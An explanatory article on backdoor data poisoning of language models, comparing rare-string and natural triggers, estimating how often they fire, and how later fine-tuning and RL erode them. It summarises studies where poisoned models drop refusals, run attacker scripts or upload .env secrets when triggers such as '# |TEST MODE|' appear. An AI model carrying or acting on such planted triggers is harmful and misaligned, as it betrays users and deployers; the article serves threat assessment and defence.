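# Rare and Natural Triggers in Poisoned Language Models: How Often They Fire, Whether They Survive Later Training, and Which Are Realistic Threats

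## What a triggered poison is, and the trade-off its author faces

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns from trillions of words of text, and nobody at the company that trains it reads more than a tiny fraction of them. Someone who can get text into that collection can influence the model without access to the developer's computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can write such text, because so much of it comes from the public internet.

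The best-known kind of poison is the backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which causes a behavior the attacker planted. For example, the model might produce gibberish, repeat confidential instructions or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer such as Quito. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model still corrects most people who suggest Quito, but it agrees with them when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase is a rare-string trigger,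 a fixed string that almost never occurs in ordinary text.

If the attacker adds no phrase and instead changes the model's answers to questions that mention Peru, the word "Peru" becomes a natural trigger, meaning a name, topic, date or ordinary string that occurs in inputs without the attacker putting it there. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) calls this a "benign trigger". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls it an "identity trigger", since the attacker leaves the input as it is. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a poison that makes a model favor one printer brand over another. It lists this poison as having no trigger, although a question about those brands sets it off.

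### Where poison can enter

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" then uses 100 billion tokens of material that improves mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage uses 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

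Post-training covers the stages that follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers to example prompts. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, DPO fits the model directly to the comparisons, whereas the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model on rankings by human annotators, who are often paid contractors.

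In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model or a program that checks a mathematical result. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a newer family of open models that still combines SFT, DPO and RL. These stages use much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for SFT and DPO, lists 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

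An outsider can get text into pretraining data by publishing web pages or editing Wikipedia. Some post-training data also comes from outsiders. *Alignment Pretraining* lists a recipe in which about 302,000 of the SFT examples, one in seven, come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot.

A data supplier, such as a contractor who writes or ranks sample answers, can tamper with SFT and preference training directly, and with RL through its prompts or the reward model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries could infiltrate such contractors, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning web data. Zhang and colleagues consider it more potent than the web route but less practical, because companies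 often check and curate their post-training data by hand.

A model supplier controls everything up to the moment of release. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes an attacker who publishes poisoned weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for others to download and fine-tune. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this model poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning. It appeals to attackers because, as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) observes, one compromised model can affect many downstream users if it is popular.

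The point of entry also determines how much later training the poison has to survive. A poison planted in a web page has to survive the rest of pretraining and all of post-training. A poison in the preference data has to survive only the RL stage, if there is one. If the poison is already in the weights when they are downloaded, it has to survive only the downloader's fine-tuning, and there may be none.

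### Measuring a triggered poison

Suppose an assistant with the Peru backdoor receives a million questions a day, each with a wrong guess attached, and 100 of them mention Peru. Five measures describe the poison.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger frequency | Share of deployment inputs that contain the trigger | 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
| Attack success rate | Share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behavior | 95 of 100, or 95% |
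| Activation rate | Share of all deployment inputs on which the trigger occurs and the behavior follows: trigger frequency × attack success rate | 95 of 1,000,000, or 0.0095% |
| False-trigger rate | Share of inputs without the trigger on which the planted behavior appears anyway | 1,000 of 999,900, or about 0.1% |
| Persistence | How much of the attack success rate remains after later training on clean data | A fall from 95% to 38% leaves two-fifths |

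Papers most often report the attack success rate, which on its own is a poor measure of harm. A backdoor can succeed on 95% of triggered inputs and still act on fewer than one in ten thousand of all inputs. Laboratory figures can also overstate how often an attack would succeed in real use. In the Quartz ledger example, success means that the model follows the user's wrong suggestion, so the test prompts have to contain one. Most real questions about Peru don't include a guess, so the model has no wrong suggestion to follow.

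False triggers deserve as much attention, because their rate applies to far more inputs. In the table they outnumber true activations by ten to one, so most complaints would come from people who never mentioned Peru. A clean model also gives in to users sometimes, so it would produce some of those 1,000 cases too, and only the excess is due to the poison.

Definitions vary between papers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, introduced a "false triggered rate" that is narrower than the one in the table. It is the average rate at which fragments of the true trigger set off the backdoor when inserted into clean texts. Souly and colleagues report nearly the complement of this as "near-trigger accuracy", the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. Their "clean accuracy" is the share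 of inputs without any trigger on which the planted behavior stays absent, so it is the complement of the table's false-trigger rate. Elsewhere, clean accuracy means the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly.

Papers define persistence differently. Fendley and colleagues define it as the attack success rate after the modification, which would be 38% in the example. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with an unpoisoned model. By that standard, a backdoor whose success rate fell from 95% to 5% could still count as persistent.

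### Stealth in the data, under test and in use

Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "stealthiness" inconsistently, sometimes for poisons that are hard to detect and sometimes for attacks that alter only a small part of the data. The term is clearer when researchers specify who would have to notice the poison and when.

A poison is stealthy in the training data if it gets past the developer's filters and the people who review examples. If a batch of questions begins with "Quartz ledger:" and ends in false answers, they can search for the odd phrase or the errors. In the Peru version, they can search only for the errors. A clean-label attack has no errors to find, because a human reader would judge the answer in every poisoned example to be correct.

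A poison stays hidden during testing if the model scores as well as a clean one. Souly and colleagues observe that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the behavior appears only under very specific conditions. Rare strings are much better hidden than natural triggers, since no standard test contains "Quartz ledger:" but a geography quiz may well ask about Peru. A defender can also examine the model's internal activations for signs of tampering, which may reveal a poison that every test missed.

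Yang and colleagues distinguish between hiding a trigger in daily use from the deployer, who can inspect incoming text, and hiding it from users. A rare word looks abnormal in a sentence, so a deployer can filter it out by measuring how improbable the text is. A long, innocent sentence about seeing a film with friends last weekend passes the filter. But film reviewers often write parts of that sentence, and if those parts set off the backdoor, users discover it by accident. A natural trigger leaves nothing odd in the input, but it exposes the planted behavior to ordinary people, so its secrecy depends on whether they recognize that behavior as wrong. Many would notice if the model named the wrong capital city, but a slight preference for one printer brand could go unnoticed for years.

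### The trade-off

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) says that an attacker wants a trigger with specificity (few false activations) and prevalence (the intended victims type it on their own). The paper's attack is in the template that formats a user's messages rather than in the model's weights. A poison in the weights must also survive later training, and according to a long-standing argument, an attacker cannot easily achieve both survival and prevalence.

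Kurita and colleagues gave an early version. A common keyword such as "the" would probably fire on unrelated text and expose the attack, they reasoned, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite it, so they assumed rare keywords from then on. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) still describes a practical trade-off for adversaries, in which rare, short triggers stay quiet and overly common words tend to fire on clean inputs. Both works treat frequent firing as a cost, which suits an attacker who plans to type the trigger personally. Someone who wants to sway the public needs the poison to fire often, and for that attacker the argument bites hardest. It has four premises:

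1. Later training corrects a planted behavior only where the trigger recurs in the later data.
2. Rare strings do not recur there.
3. Natural triggers do recur there, and in examples that show the contrary, normal behavior.
4. A trigger that is rare in training data is also rare in use.

The first premise rests on the fact that a training example mainly changes the parts of the model used to process it. Kurita and colleagues apply this to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word in a model. If a word rarely appears in the fine-tuning data, its embedding hardly changes. *Fine-mixing* (2022) describes the same problem for defenders, whose small clean dataset may contain only frequent words and so leave the trigger word's embedding almost as the attacker set it.

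The third premise depends on contradicting examples, which are later training examples that contain the trigger but show the normal behavior instead of the planted one. If one SFT example in 10,000 mentions Peru, a set of 2.1 million contains about 210 such mentions, and each one in which the assistant politely rejects a wrong guess weakens the backdoor. The same set would contain no contradicting examples for the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

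If all four premises hold, no trigger combines high persistence with a high activation rate, unless the attacker supplies the trigger. The response to a rare string survives later training but hardly anyone types the string, while a natural trigger appears every day but the model has already unlearned the planted response. Under the first premise, later training can correct the behavior only if the trigger recurs, but recurrence alone may not be enough. The conclusion about natural triggers therefore also requires that a realistic number of contradicting examples be enough to remove the behavior.

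Researchers can test each premise separately. To test the first, they can delete every instance of the trigger from a dataset and train a poisoned model further on it. If the attack success rate still falls, the cause is drift (the change in a model's weights from later training that never mentions the trigger), and rare strings are less durable than the argument assumes. To test the second, they can count how often the trigger appears in the data for each training stage, which open releases such as Olmo 3 include.

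Checking the third premise requires counting the examples that mention the trigger and then reading them, because an example about Peruvian cooking mentions Peru without contradicting the poison. If most examples are like this, a natural trigger could keep its attack success rate and fire often, which is the worst outcome for a defender. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) isolates the effect of recurrence by comparing how well the backdoor works with nine trigger words that each occur between 128 and 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data.

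Testing the fourth premise means comparing the training data with the inputs that a particular deployment receives, and the two can differ widely. The name of a company's internal software library may be almost absent from the web but appear in half the requests its engineers send to a coding assistant. Such a name is a target-specific trigger, meaning a natural trigger that is rare in training data overall but common in one victim's inputs. An attacker can also supply the trigger instead of waiting for someone to type it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a website owner who places a trigger string in the site's own pages, so that any poisoned model that retrieves them produces gibberish.

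## Estimating how often a trigger will fire

Estimating how often a trigger will fire starts with identifying who puts it in the model's input. Depending on who that is, the trigger's frequency in ordinary inputs may determine the estimate or hardly affect it.

### Who supplies the trigger

An attacker with access to the model can type the trigger themselves, for example to get answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give. How often other people use the trigger then affects only the risk of exposure. The trigger can also be a word in the model's own output. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) poisoned four chat models to drop their refusals once the word "dormant" had appeared in one of their own earlier answers. The attacker opens with a harmless question that tends to draw out the word, then makes the harmful request in the next message. In the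 main tests, the word appeared in 22% to 65% of conversations, and the models then complied 84% to 100% of the time. The published attack success rate counts only conversations in which the word appeared, so the overall rate also depends on how often it appears. For Llama 2 at the lowest dose of poison, the overall rate was 60% × 94%, or about 56%, although better opening questions made the word appear in close to 100% of conversations.

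Attackers can also leave the trigger in content that an agent reads. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by opening web pages or running commands. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small command-line agents on poisoned pretraining data. Their rare-string trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, and the planted behavior was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They simulated the attack by placing the marks in a ticket excerpt, chat message, log or configuration fragment attached to an ordinary task. This attacker doesn't need an account with the victim's service but does need the agent to read the text.

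Planted text has no effect if it never reaches an agent, however many copies the attacker publishes. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, simulated a search tool that ranks its results and passes only the top five to the agent. Attacker-written text that stuck to the user's subject reached the top five almost every time. Adding blunt instructions lowered that rate to 66%, and only 27% also got past a content filter.

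In other attacks, the victim supplies the trigger without knowing it. Zhang and Pei poisoned assistants for livestreamers, Alzheimer's caregivers and students of AI. Their triggers are combinations of words that these people type anyway, such as "OBS" (a streaming program) and "Twitch". The model then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server. Hu and colleagues tested a similar idea with file paths that contain a company's name. An attacker can also keep a natural trigger in the conversation. In Zhang and Pei's design, the server's replies contain the trigger words so that the model repeats them.

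A date can also be a trigger. Many assistants receive the current date in a hidden instruction, so the frequency of a trigger such as "any date after March 1" rises from zero to almost 100% overnight. A yearly average is misleading here, because a trigger that holds on one day a year has an average frequency of 0.27% but appears in every input on that day. The frequency of names also changes over time, since people ask about a politician far more often before an election. For date and name triggers, a defender should estimate the frequency in each period separately.

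### Counting expected activations

One formula covers all these cases:

E = (N × q + K) × s

E is the expected number of activations in a period, N is the number of inputs, and q is the trigger frequency. K is the number of extra times the attacker exposes the model to the trigger, and s is the surviving attack success rate, measured after all later training. The formula doesn't require activations to be independent, because expected values add whether or not they are.

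Suppose an assistant receives 30 million inputs a month. All the values below are invented for illustration.

| Trigger | q | N × q | K | s | E per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string that nobody delivers | 1 in 10 billion | 0.003 | 0 | 90% | 0.0027 |
| A politician's name | 1 in 20,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 2% | 30 |
| The same random string, planted in web pages | 1 in 10 billion | 0.003 | 2,000 | 90% | about 1,800 |

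If nobody plants the random string in web pages, it fires about once in 31 years. The politician's name fires about 11,000 times as often, even though later training has almost erased the response to it. If someone does plant the string in web pages, it fires more often than the name. This would be true even if later training had not weakened the response to the name at all, because the name would then fire only 1,500 times a month.

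The third row depends heavily on two guesses, K and s. A defender can check K against the agent's records of the pages it fetched. The 90% used for s is a high estimate for this kind of attack. The largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command on an average of 1.8% of tries with the rare string. If s is 1.8%, the planted string fires 36 times a month, about as often as the name.

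The success rate may also differ between triggers that occur naturally and those that the attacker delivers, since the surrounding text differs. The formula then becomes E = N × q × s₁ + K × s₂, where s₁ is the success rate for natural triggers and s₂ the rate for delivered ones. Both rates should be measured on inputs like those expected in deployment. For example, an accidental "dormant" in a chat about bank accounts has no visible effect unless the user then makes a harmful request. E also doesn't measure severity, and one run of an attacker's script on a company's server may do more damage than a thousand slanted printer recommendations.

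### Reading trigger frequency from chat logs

For a natural trigger, the estimate depends mostly on q, which researchers can measure in collections of real conversations. The best-known collection is WildChat, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record what they typed. It contains a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured the share of English conversation rounds that contain a given word, both in WildChat and in two collections of largely machine-generated conversations.

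| Word | WildChat | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| explain | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| python | 3.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| dormant | 0.19% | 0.057% | 0.020% |
| petrichor | 0.0042% | 0.0079% | 0 |

The frequency of "explain" is similar in all three sources, but that of "dormant" differs almost tenfold. For the assistant with 30 million inputs a month, WildChat's figure implies about 58,000 occurrences of "dormant" and ChatAlpaca's about 6,000. The frequency of topic words depends on who is talking and why, so a log from the deployment itself gives a better estimate than any public one.

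Which text to count depends on where the trigger works. A round normally includes the model's reply, so these figures overstate how often users type a word. But a chatbot usually processes the earlier messages again each time it answers, so a trigger typed once can be present for the rest of the conversation, and a count of single messages would understate q. A word search can also count unintended meanings, such as the month when the trigger is the surname May, or the snake when it is the programming language Python.

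Logs are nearly useless for estimating how often rare strings occur. If a string never appears in n turns, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 3/n. No occurrence in 2.5 million turns is still consistent with a frequency of 1.2 per million, or 36 occurrences a month in the example. Likewise, the absence of "petrichor" from ChatAlpaca doesn't mean that nobody uses the word. For a truly random string, calculating the probability works better. Ten random lowercase letters have about 141 trillion possible combinations, so the chance that a particular one appears is negligible unless it has leaked or somebody is spreading it.

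WildChat is also getting old. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), its transcripts run from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Fewer than half, 478,498 of 1,039,785, are in English. The log therefore provides little evidence about politicians who have become prominent since then, or about the files and web pages that today's agents read.

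A newer version of the collection runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its later daily counts and used only conversations from before September 2024. The analysis also dropped 3,099 scrambled internet addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of over 200 each, compared with 1.4 for the remaining addresses. One automated account can make a phrase look popular by repeating it, so it helps to count the different addresses that used a trigger as well as the messages that contained it.

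### Repeated tries

A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker who gets many tries. If each try succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per try, this is about 81% for 32 tries and just above 95% for 59. The expected number of successes in 32 tries is 1.6. Repeating a prompt helps a tester in the same way.

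For most of their results, Hu and colleagues let the agent attempt each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. They did this because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once on 10.5% of prompts, compared with 1.8% of single attempts.

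Real tries are often far from independent. In one of the training runs, the agent produced the command on 3.96% of tries. If tries were independent, 32 of them at that rate would succeed at least once on 73% of prompts, but Hu and colleagues measured 20.0%. The successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. If a fifth of all prompts set off the command 20% of the time and the rest never did, the average would be 4% per try, and 32 tries would succeed at least once on almost exactly a fifth of the prompts, very close to the measured figure.

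Which figure to use depends on what the attacker repeats. If the same agent performs the same task 32 times, the measured 20% is the right estimate. If the trigger reaches 32 different tasks, each is a fresh draw from the whole range of prompts, and the chance of at least one success returns to about 73%. Hu and colleagues' many-users argument for their measure fits the second case better, so their 32-try figures are too low for an attacker whose trigger reaches many different tasks.

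The rate at which a trigger fires also depends on chance in training, and more tries don't average this out because everyone who uses a model shares the result of the same training run. Across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the rate per try ranged from 0.2% to 4.0%. With 2,000 deliveries a month, that is 4 to 80 activations.

Some attacks need repeated successes. Zhang and Pei's attacker, for example, collects personal details over several turns. Their triggers of two or three words fired 97% of the time, and 81% of the server's steering replies got past the ranking and the stricter of two filters. If both have to work, each turn succeeds 79% of the time. The chance of at least one success in five turns is above 99.9%, but the chance of five successes is only 30%. Zhang and Pei estimate that a fully cooperative user gives away 7.8 of ten details in five turns,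 but only 2.6 if there is a 50% chance at each turn that the user continues and the trigger stays in the conversation.

### False triggers and near misses

The formula for E leaves out false triggers, which add roughly N × f unwanted outputs, where f is the false-trigger rate. Zhang and Pei tested triggers of one to five words on 5,000 general questions. On Qwen-7B, the smallest of their three models, the false-trigger rate fell from 1.2% with one word to 0.3% with two and 0.1% with four or five. At 30 million general questions a month, those rates would produce 360,000, 90,000 and 30,000 false triggers. The attack success rate rose from about 94% to 98% over the same range of trigger lengths. The lowest false-trigger rates are rough, since 0.1% of 5,000 is five questions. Even a test with no false triggers would have been consistent with a true rate of 0.06%.

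A longer combination also occurs less often, though the drop can be small if the words often appear together. For example, if 2% of questions to a streaming assistant mention OBS and 40% of those also mention Twitch (both figures are invented), the pair occurs in 0.8% of questions. Multiplying the separate frequencies of the two words would give a much lower figure, because that method is only accurate when the words occur independently.

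General questions are an easy test because few of them come close to the trigger. A livestreamer's question that mentions OBS but not Twitch is a harder test. In 2021, Yang and colleagues introduced a measure for such near misses, based on fragments of the trigger. Attacks at that time targeted small text classifiers rather than chatbots, but the problem the measure exposed remains. When they poisoned a film-review classifier with a sentence about a cinema visit with friends, the full sentence caused the intended error 96% of the time. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" caused it 94% of the time, and a fragment that mentioned only the cinema caused it 40% of the time. A clean classifier made the same error on about 6% of reviews.

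Across five datasets, fragments of trigger sentences set off the backdoor in 55% to 99% of cases on average. Yang and colleagues then trained classifiers to respond only when three separate words appeared together, using counterexamples that contained just two of them. This cut the average to between 4% and 10%. To estimate how often false triggers will occur, a defender has to multiply this rate by how often people write the fragment.

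Very common trigger words cause a different kind of leak, in which the attack also succeeds without the trigger. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* describes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. With the rare string "cf" as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 53.5% of requests with the trigger and 2.3% without it. With "here", the figures were 65.9% and 61.3%. Adding the word raised the success rate by less than five percentage points, so the attack had weakened the model's refusals with or without the trigger. The paper attributes this to the overlap between "here" and ordinary contexts. The attacker in these tests edited the model's weights directly. Data poisoning might better confine the attack to requests with the trigger, because the poisoned training data can include refusals of requests without it.

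Using a longer trigger did not help there in the same way as it did for Zhang and Pei. A rare three-word phrase kept false triggers down to 1.0%, but its attack success rate was only 28.8%, about half that of "cf". The way the attacker plants the backdoor evidently matters as much as the number of words in the trigger.

Natural-language triggers can also fire when reworded. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, always paired with an instruction to respond only within start and end tags. When asked unrelated questions, such as what it would do as world leader, the model gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 11.2% and 10.0% with two rewordings, and less than 0.2% with no instruction.

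In a second experiment, the trigger was an instruction to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". That phrase produced harmful answers 17.5% of the time, and versions in which the duck quacks, walks or is only probable produced them 15.0% to 23.8% of the time. Saxena concludes that the model responds to the meaning of the trigger. But shared words could explain much of the effect, because both rewordings in the first experiment kept the tags and all the phrases in the second kept the word "duck". Each percentage is also based on 400 answers to only eight questions, so the apparently higher rate for the quacking version may be noise.

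If a backdoor also responds to rewordings of its trigger, counting only the exact phrase can badly understate how often it fires. A better estimate multiplies each wording's frequency by its success rate and adds the results. Suppose, with invented values, that the exact phrase occurs in one input in 10 million and works 20% of the time, while rewordings occur in one in 100,000 and work 10% of the time. In a month with 30 million inputs, the exact phrase would account for 0.6 activations and the rewordings for 30.

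## Working out what later training does to a trigger

The surviving success rate s is the hardest value to estimate in the formula for expected activations, because much of the training that determines it may not have happened yet. Later training can weaken a planted behavior in three ways, and each depends on different features of the training data.

| Force | What the later data must contain | Example for the Peru backdoor |
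|---|---|---|
| Contradicting examples | The trigger, together with normal behavior | The assistant corrects a user who suggests Quito as the capital of Peru |
| Training against the behavior, whatever the trigger | Normal behavior in similar situations, without the trigger | The assistant corrects a user who suggests Sydney as the capital of Australia |
| Drift | Nothing in particular | The assistant learns to write database queries |

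Examples that contradict the backdoor weaken it most directly, since they train the model to behave normally on the inputs the attacker cares about. Examples that correct someone about Australia's capital can also weaken the Peru backdoor, but only to the extent that the model handles the two questions alike. An attacker who mixed clean questions about other countries into the poison has already trained the model to treat Peru differently. Training on database queries is unrelated to capitals, but it changes weights that the backdoor also relies on, so it may damage the backdoor.

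Strictly, drift covers every effect of data that never mentions the trigger, so it includes the corrections about Australia. These corrections deserve separate treatment because a developer can plan them without knowing the trigger, by training the model not to agree with false suggestions. Accidental damage, by contrast, depends on choices the developer makes for other reasons, such as the learning rate.

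The argument for a trade-off counts only contradicting examples, so the other two forces matter most for rare strings.

### Embeddings and the layers that read them

The case for rare triggers begins with the input embeddings, a table with one row for each token. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is how fast the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) would rise if that weight increased. If a token doesn't occur in a batch of examples, the model doesn't use its row for that batch, so changing the row wouldn't affect the loss and the row's gradient is exactly zero.

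In practice, a token's embedding row can change slightly even if the token never appears in the training text, for two reasons. First, some models have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same table to read tokens and to predict the next one. Every prediction gives each token in the vocabulary some probability, and training pushes down the tokens that didn't come next in proportion to that probability. An absent token's row therefore gets a small gradient from every position in the text. Second, weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, also changes the row unless the developer exempts embeddings. This second effect is usually negligible. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay setting of 0.01, 3,000 steps shrink a weight by 0.15%.

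A bigger problem for the argument is that many rare strings consist of ordinary tokens. "Quartz ledger:" is rare as a phrase, but texts about minerals contain "quartz" and texts about accounting contain "ledger", so later training does change the embeddings of both words. But it includes no examples that would correct the model's response to the combination.

That response also depends on the layers after the embeddings, which have to detect the phrase, carry that information forward to the point where the answer begins, and change the answer. The weights that do this also process every other input, so they change with every batch of later training. Even if an embedding stays exactly as the attacker left it, the layers that use it may eventually stop responding to it in the same way.

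### The effect of one clean training step

A short calculation gives the direction of that change. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyze why some backdoors survive SFT. Let θ be the model's weights. The backdoor loss, L_bd, is the average of −log(probability of the planted output) over inputs that contain the trigger, so a low value means a strong backdoor. The clean loss, L_cl, is the ordinary training loss on clean data. The gradients of these losses with respect to θ are G_bd and G_cl.

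One training step on clean data with learning rate η moves the weights a short way against the clean gradient:

θ′ = θ − η G_cl

For a small move, the change in any loss is approximately its own gradient times the move:

L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) + G_bd · (θ′ − θ) = L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The backdoor loss therefore changes by −η times the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the inner product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in broadly the same direction, the clean step strengthens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step has no first-order effect.

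A contradicting example pairs a triggered input with the opposite output, so its product is reliably negative. An example that corrects the same behavior without the trigger also tends to have a negative product, but one closer to zero if the model processes triggered and untriggered inputs differently. For unrelated data, the product could have either sign and may be close to zero.

The result holds only for one small step at a time. Both gradients change after each step, so predicting the outcome of a whole training run would require recomputing them throughout. Zhan and colleagues note the same limitation and add that the calculation doesn't predict the effects of RL.

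### A toy calculation

The effect of contradicting examples is easiest to see in an artificial model with a single weight. Suppose the model's response to the trigger depends only on a logit z, and it produces the planted behavior with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the backdoor loss is then −(1 − p), and the slope of the loss on a contradicting example is p. Their product, −p(1 − p), is always negative, so training on the two losses moves z in opposite directions. Each gradient step on a contradicting example lowers z by ηp, where η is the learning rate.

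Suppose the logit z starts at 4, which gives a success rate of 98%, and η is 0.1. Each contradicting example then lowers the logit by 0.1 times the current success rate. About 50 examples bring the success rate down to 50%, and 100 bring it to about 18%. Progress then slows because the model already behaves normally on most triggered inputs, so each example lowers the logit by less. It takes about 200 examples in total to reach 7% and about 1,000 to reach 1%.

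The table applies this to a run of 100,000 later examples.

| Trigger in the toy model | Later examples with the trigger | Contradicting examples | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, absent from the data | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Name in 1 of 1,000 examples, always contradicted | 100 | 100 | 18% |
| Same name, contradicted one time in five | 100 | 20 | 89% |
| Same name, never contradicted | 100 | 0 | 98% |

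The number of times the trigger appears in the later data is therefore only an upper limit on the number of corrections. Someone who counted all 100 mentions of the name as corrections would predict 18% even where the true figure is 89% or 98%.

The backdoor's initial strength also matters, and the usual tests measure it badly. A backdoor with a logit of 8 initially succeeds 99.97% of the time, compared with 98% for one with a logit of 4, a difference that 100 test prompts would rarely detect. Yet after 50 contradicting examples, the stronger backdoor still succeeds about 95% of the time and the weaker one about 50%.

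These percentages are not forecasts, because the step size of 0.1 is arbitrary and real examples differ in how much they change the model. The toy model also leaves out the other two forces, so it predicts no loss for a trigger that never recurs.

### A backdoor that faded without contradiction

Zhan and colleagues tested that prediction on coding agents by planting a backdoor in each of three models from the Qwen-Coder family. When an agent read code containing the comment "# |TEST MODE|", it ran a command that uploaded the .env file, which typically holds passwords and access keys, to the attacker's server. The poisoned training data paired each example containing the comment and the malicious command with one that had the same context but no comment and a normal response.

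They then trained the model further, as a developer who had downloaded it without knowing about the backdoor might. They ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software problems, followed by 150 steps of RL on 1,600 programming tasks. The RL reward was for resolving the problem, with partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one. At each point they measured the attack success rate on 100 inputs with the trigger.

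| Model size (parameters) | Before later training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The comment "# |TEST MODE|" is so odd that it is very unlikely to occur in the clean records, so contradicting examples can hardly explain the fall. This is strong evidence against the premise that later training corrects a behavior only where the trigger recurs. But the backdoor survived in a weaker form. Each time the researchers evaluated the model during RL, none of 100 matching inputs without the trigger set off the command.

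The experiment can't show how much of the loss was accidental. The clean records came from the same kind of work as the poisoned ones, and in each clean record the agent read some code and then did something normal, so training on them amounted to training against the behavior on inputs without the trigger. A run on poetry or medical questions would have been a purer test of drift.

The figures are also rough because they come from only 100 test inputs. A measured rate of 20% is consistent with a true rate from about 13% to 29%, and each change of one percentage point during RL represents a single input. In the 30-billion-parameter model, planting the backdoor had already cut the score on a standard programming test from 34% to 7% before SFT. That model was badly damaged, so its backdoor may not be typical of one in an undamaged model of that size.

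Survival also depended on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's datasets partly overlapped, the backdoor kept 40% of its success in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest one, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate. The poisoned datasets also differed in size, so overlap may not explain the whole gap, but a defender shouldn't assume that the 20% figure holds for other data.

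Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%, and it stayed at 16% during a further 800. When Zhan and colleagues switched to 4,871 records that the model hadn't seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The main SFT run had already gone through its 5,000 records almost five times. A model that has nearly memorized its training data produces small clean gradients, which barely affect the backdoor according to the formula above. New records would produce larger gradients. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because the new records showed failed attempts at fixing the problem and that run was also longer, but it suggests that a defender should count distinct clean examples as well as training steps.

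RL may have had a small effect because it involved so little training. Its learning rate was 100 times lower than in SFT, and it ran for 20 times fewer steps. If the learning rate times the number of steps roughly measures how far training can move the weights, SFT could move them at least 2,000 times as far. A much larger RL run might erode the trigger more.

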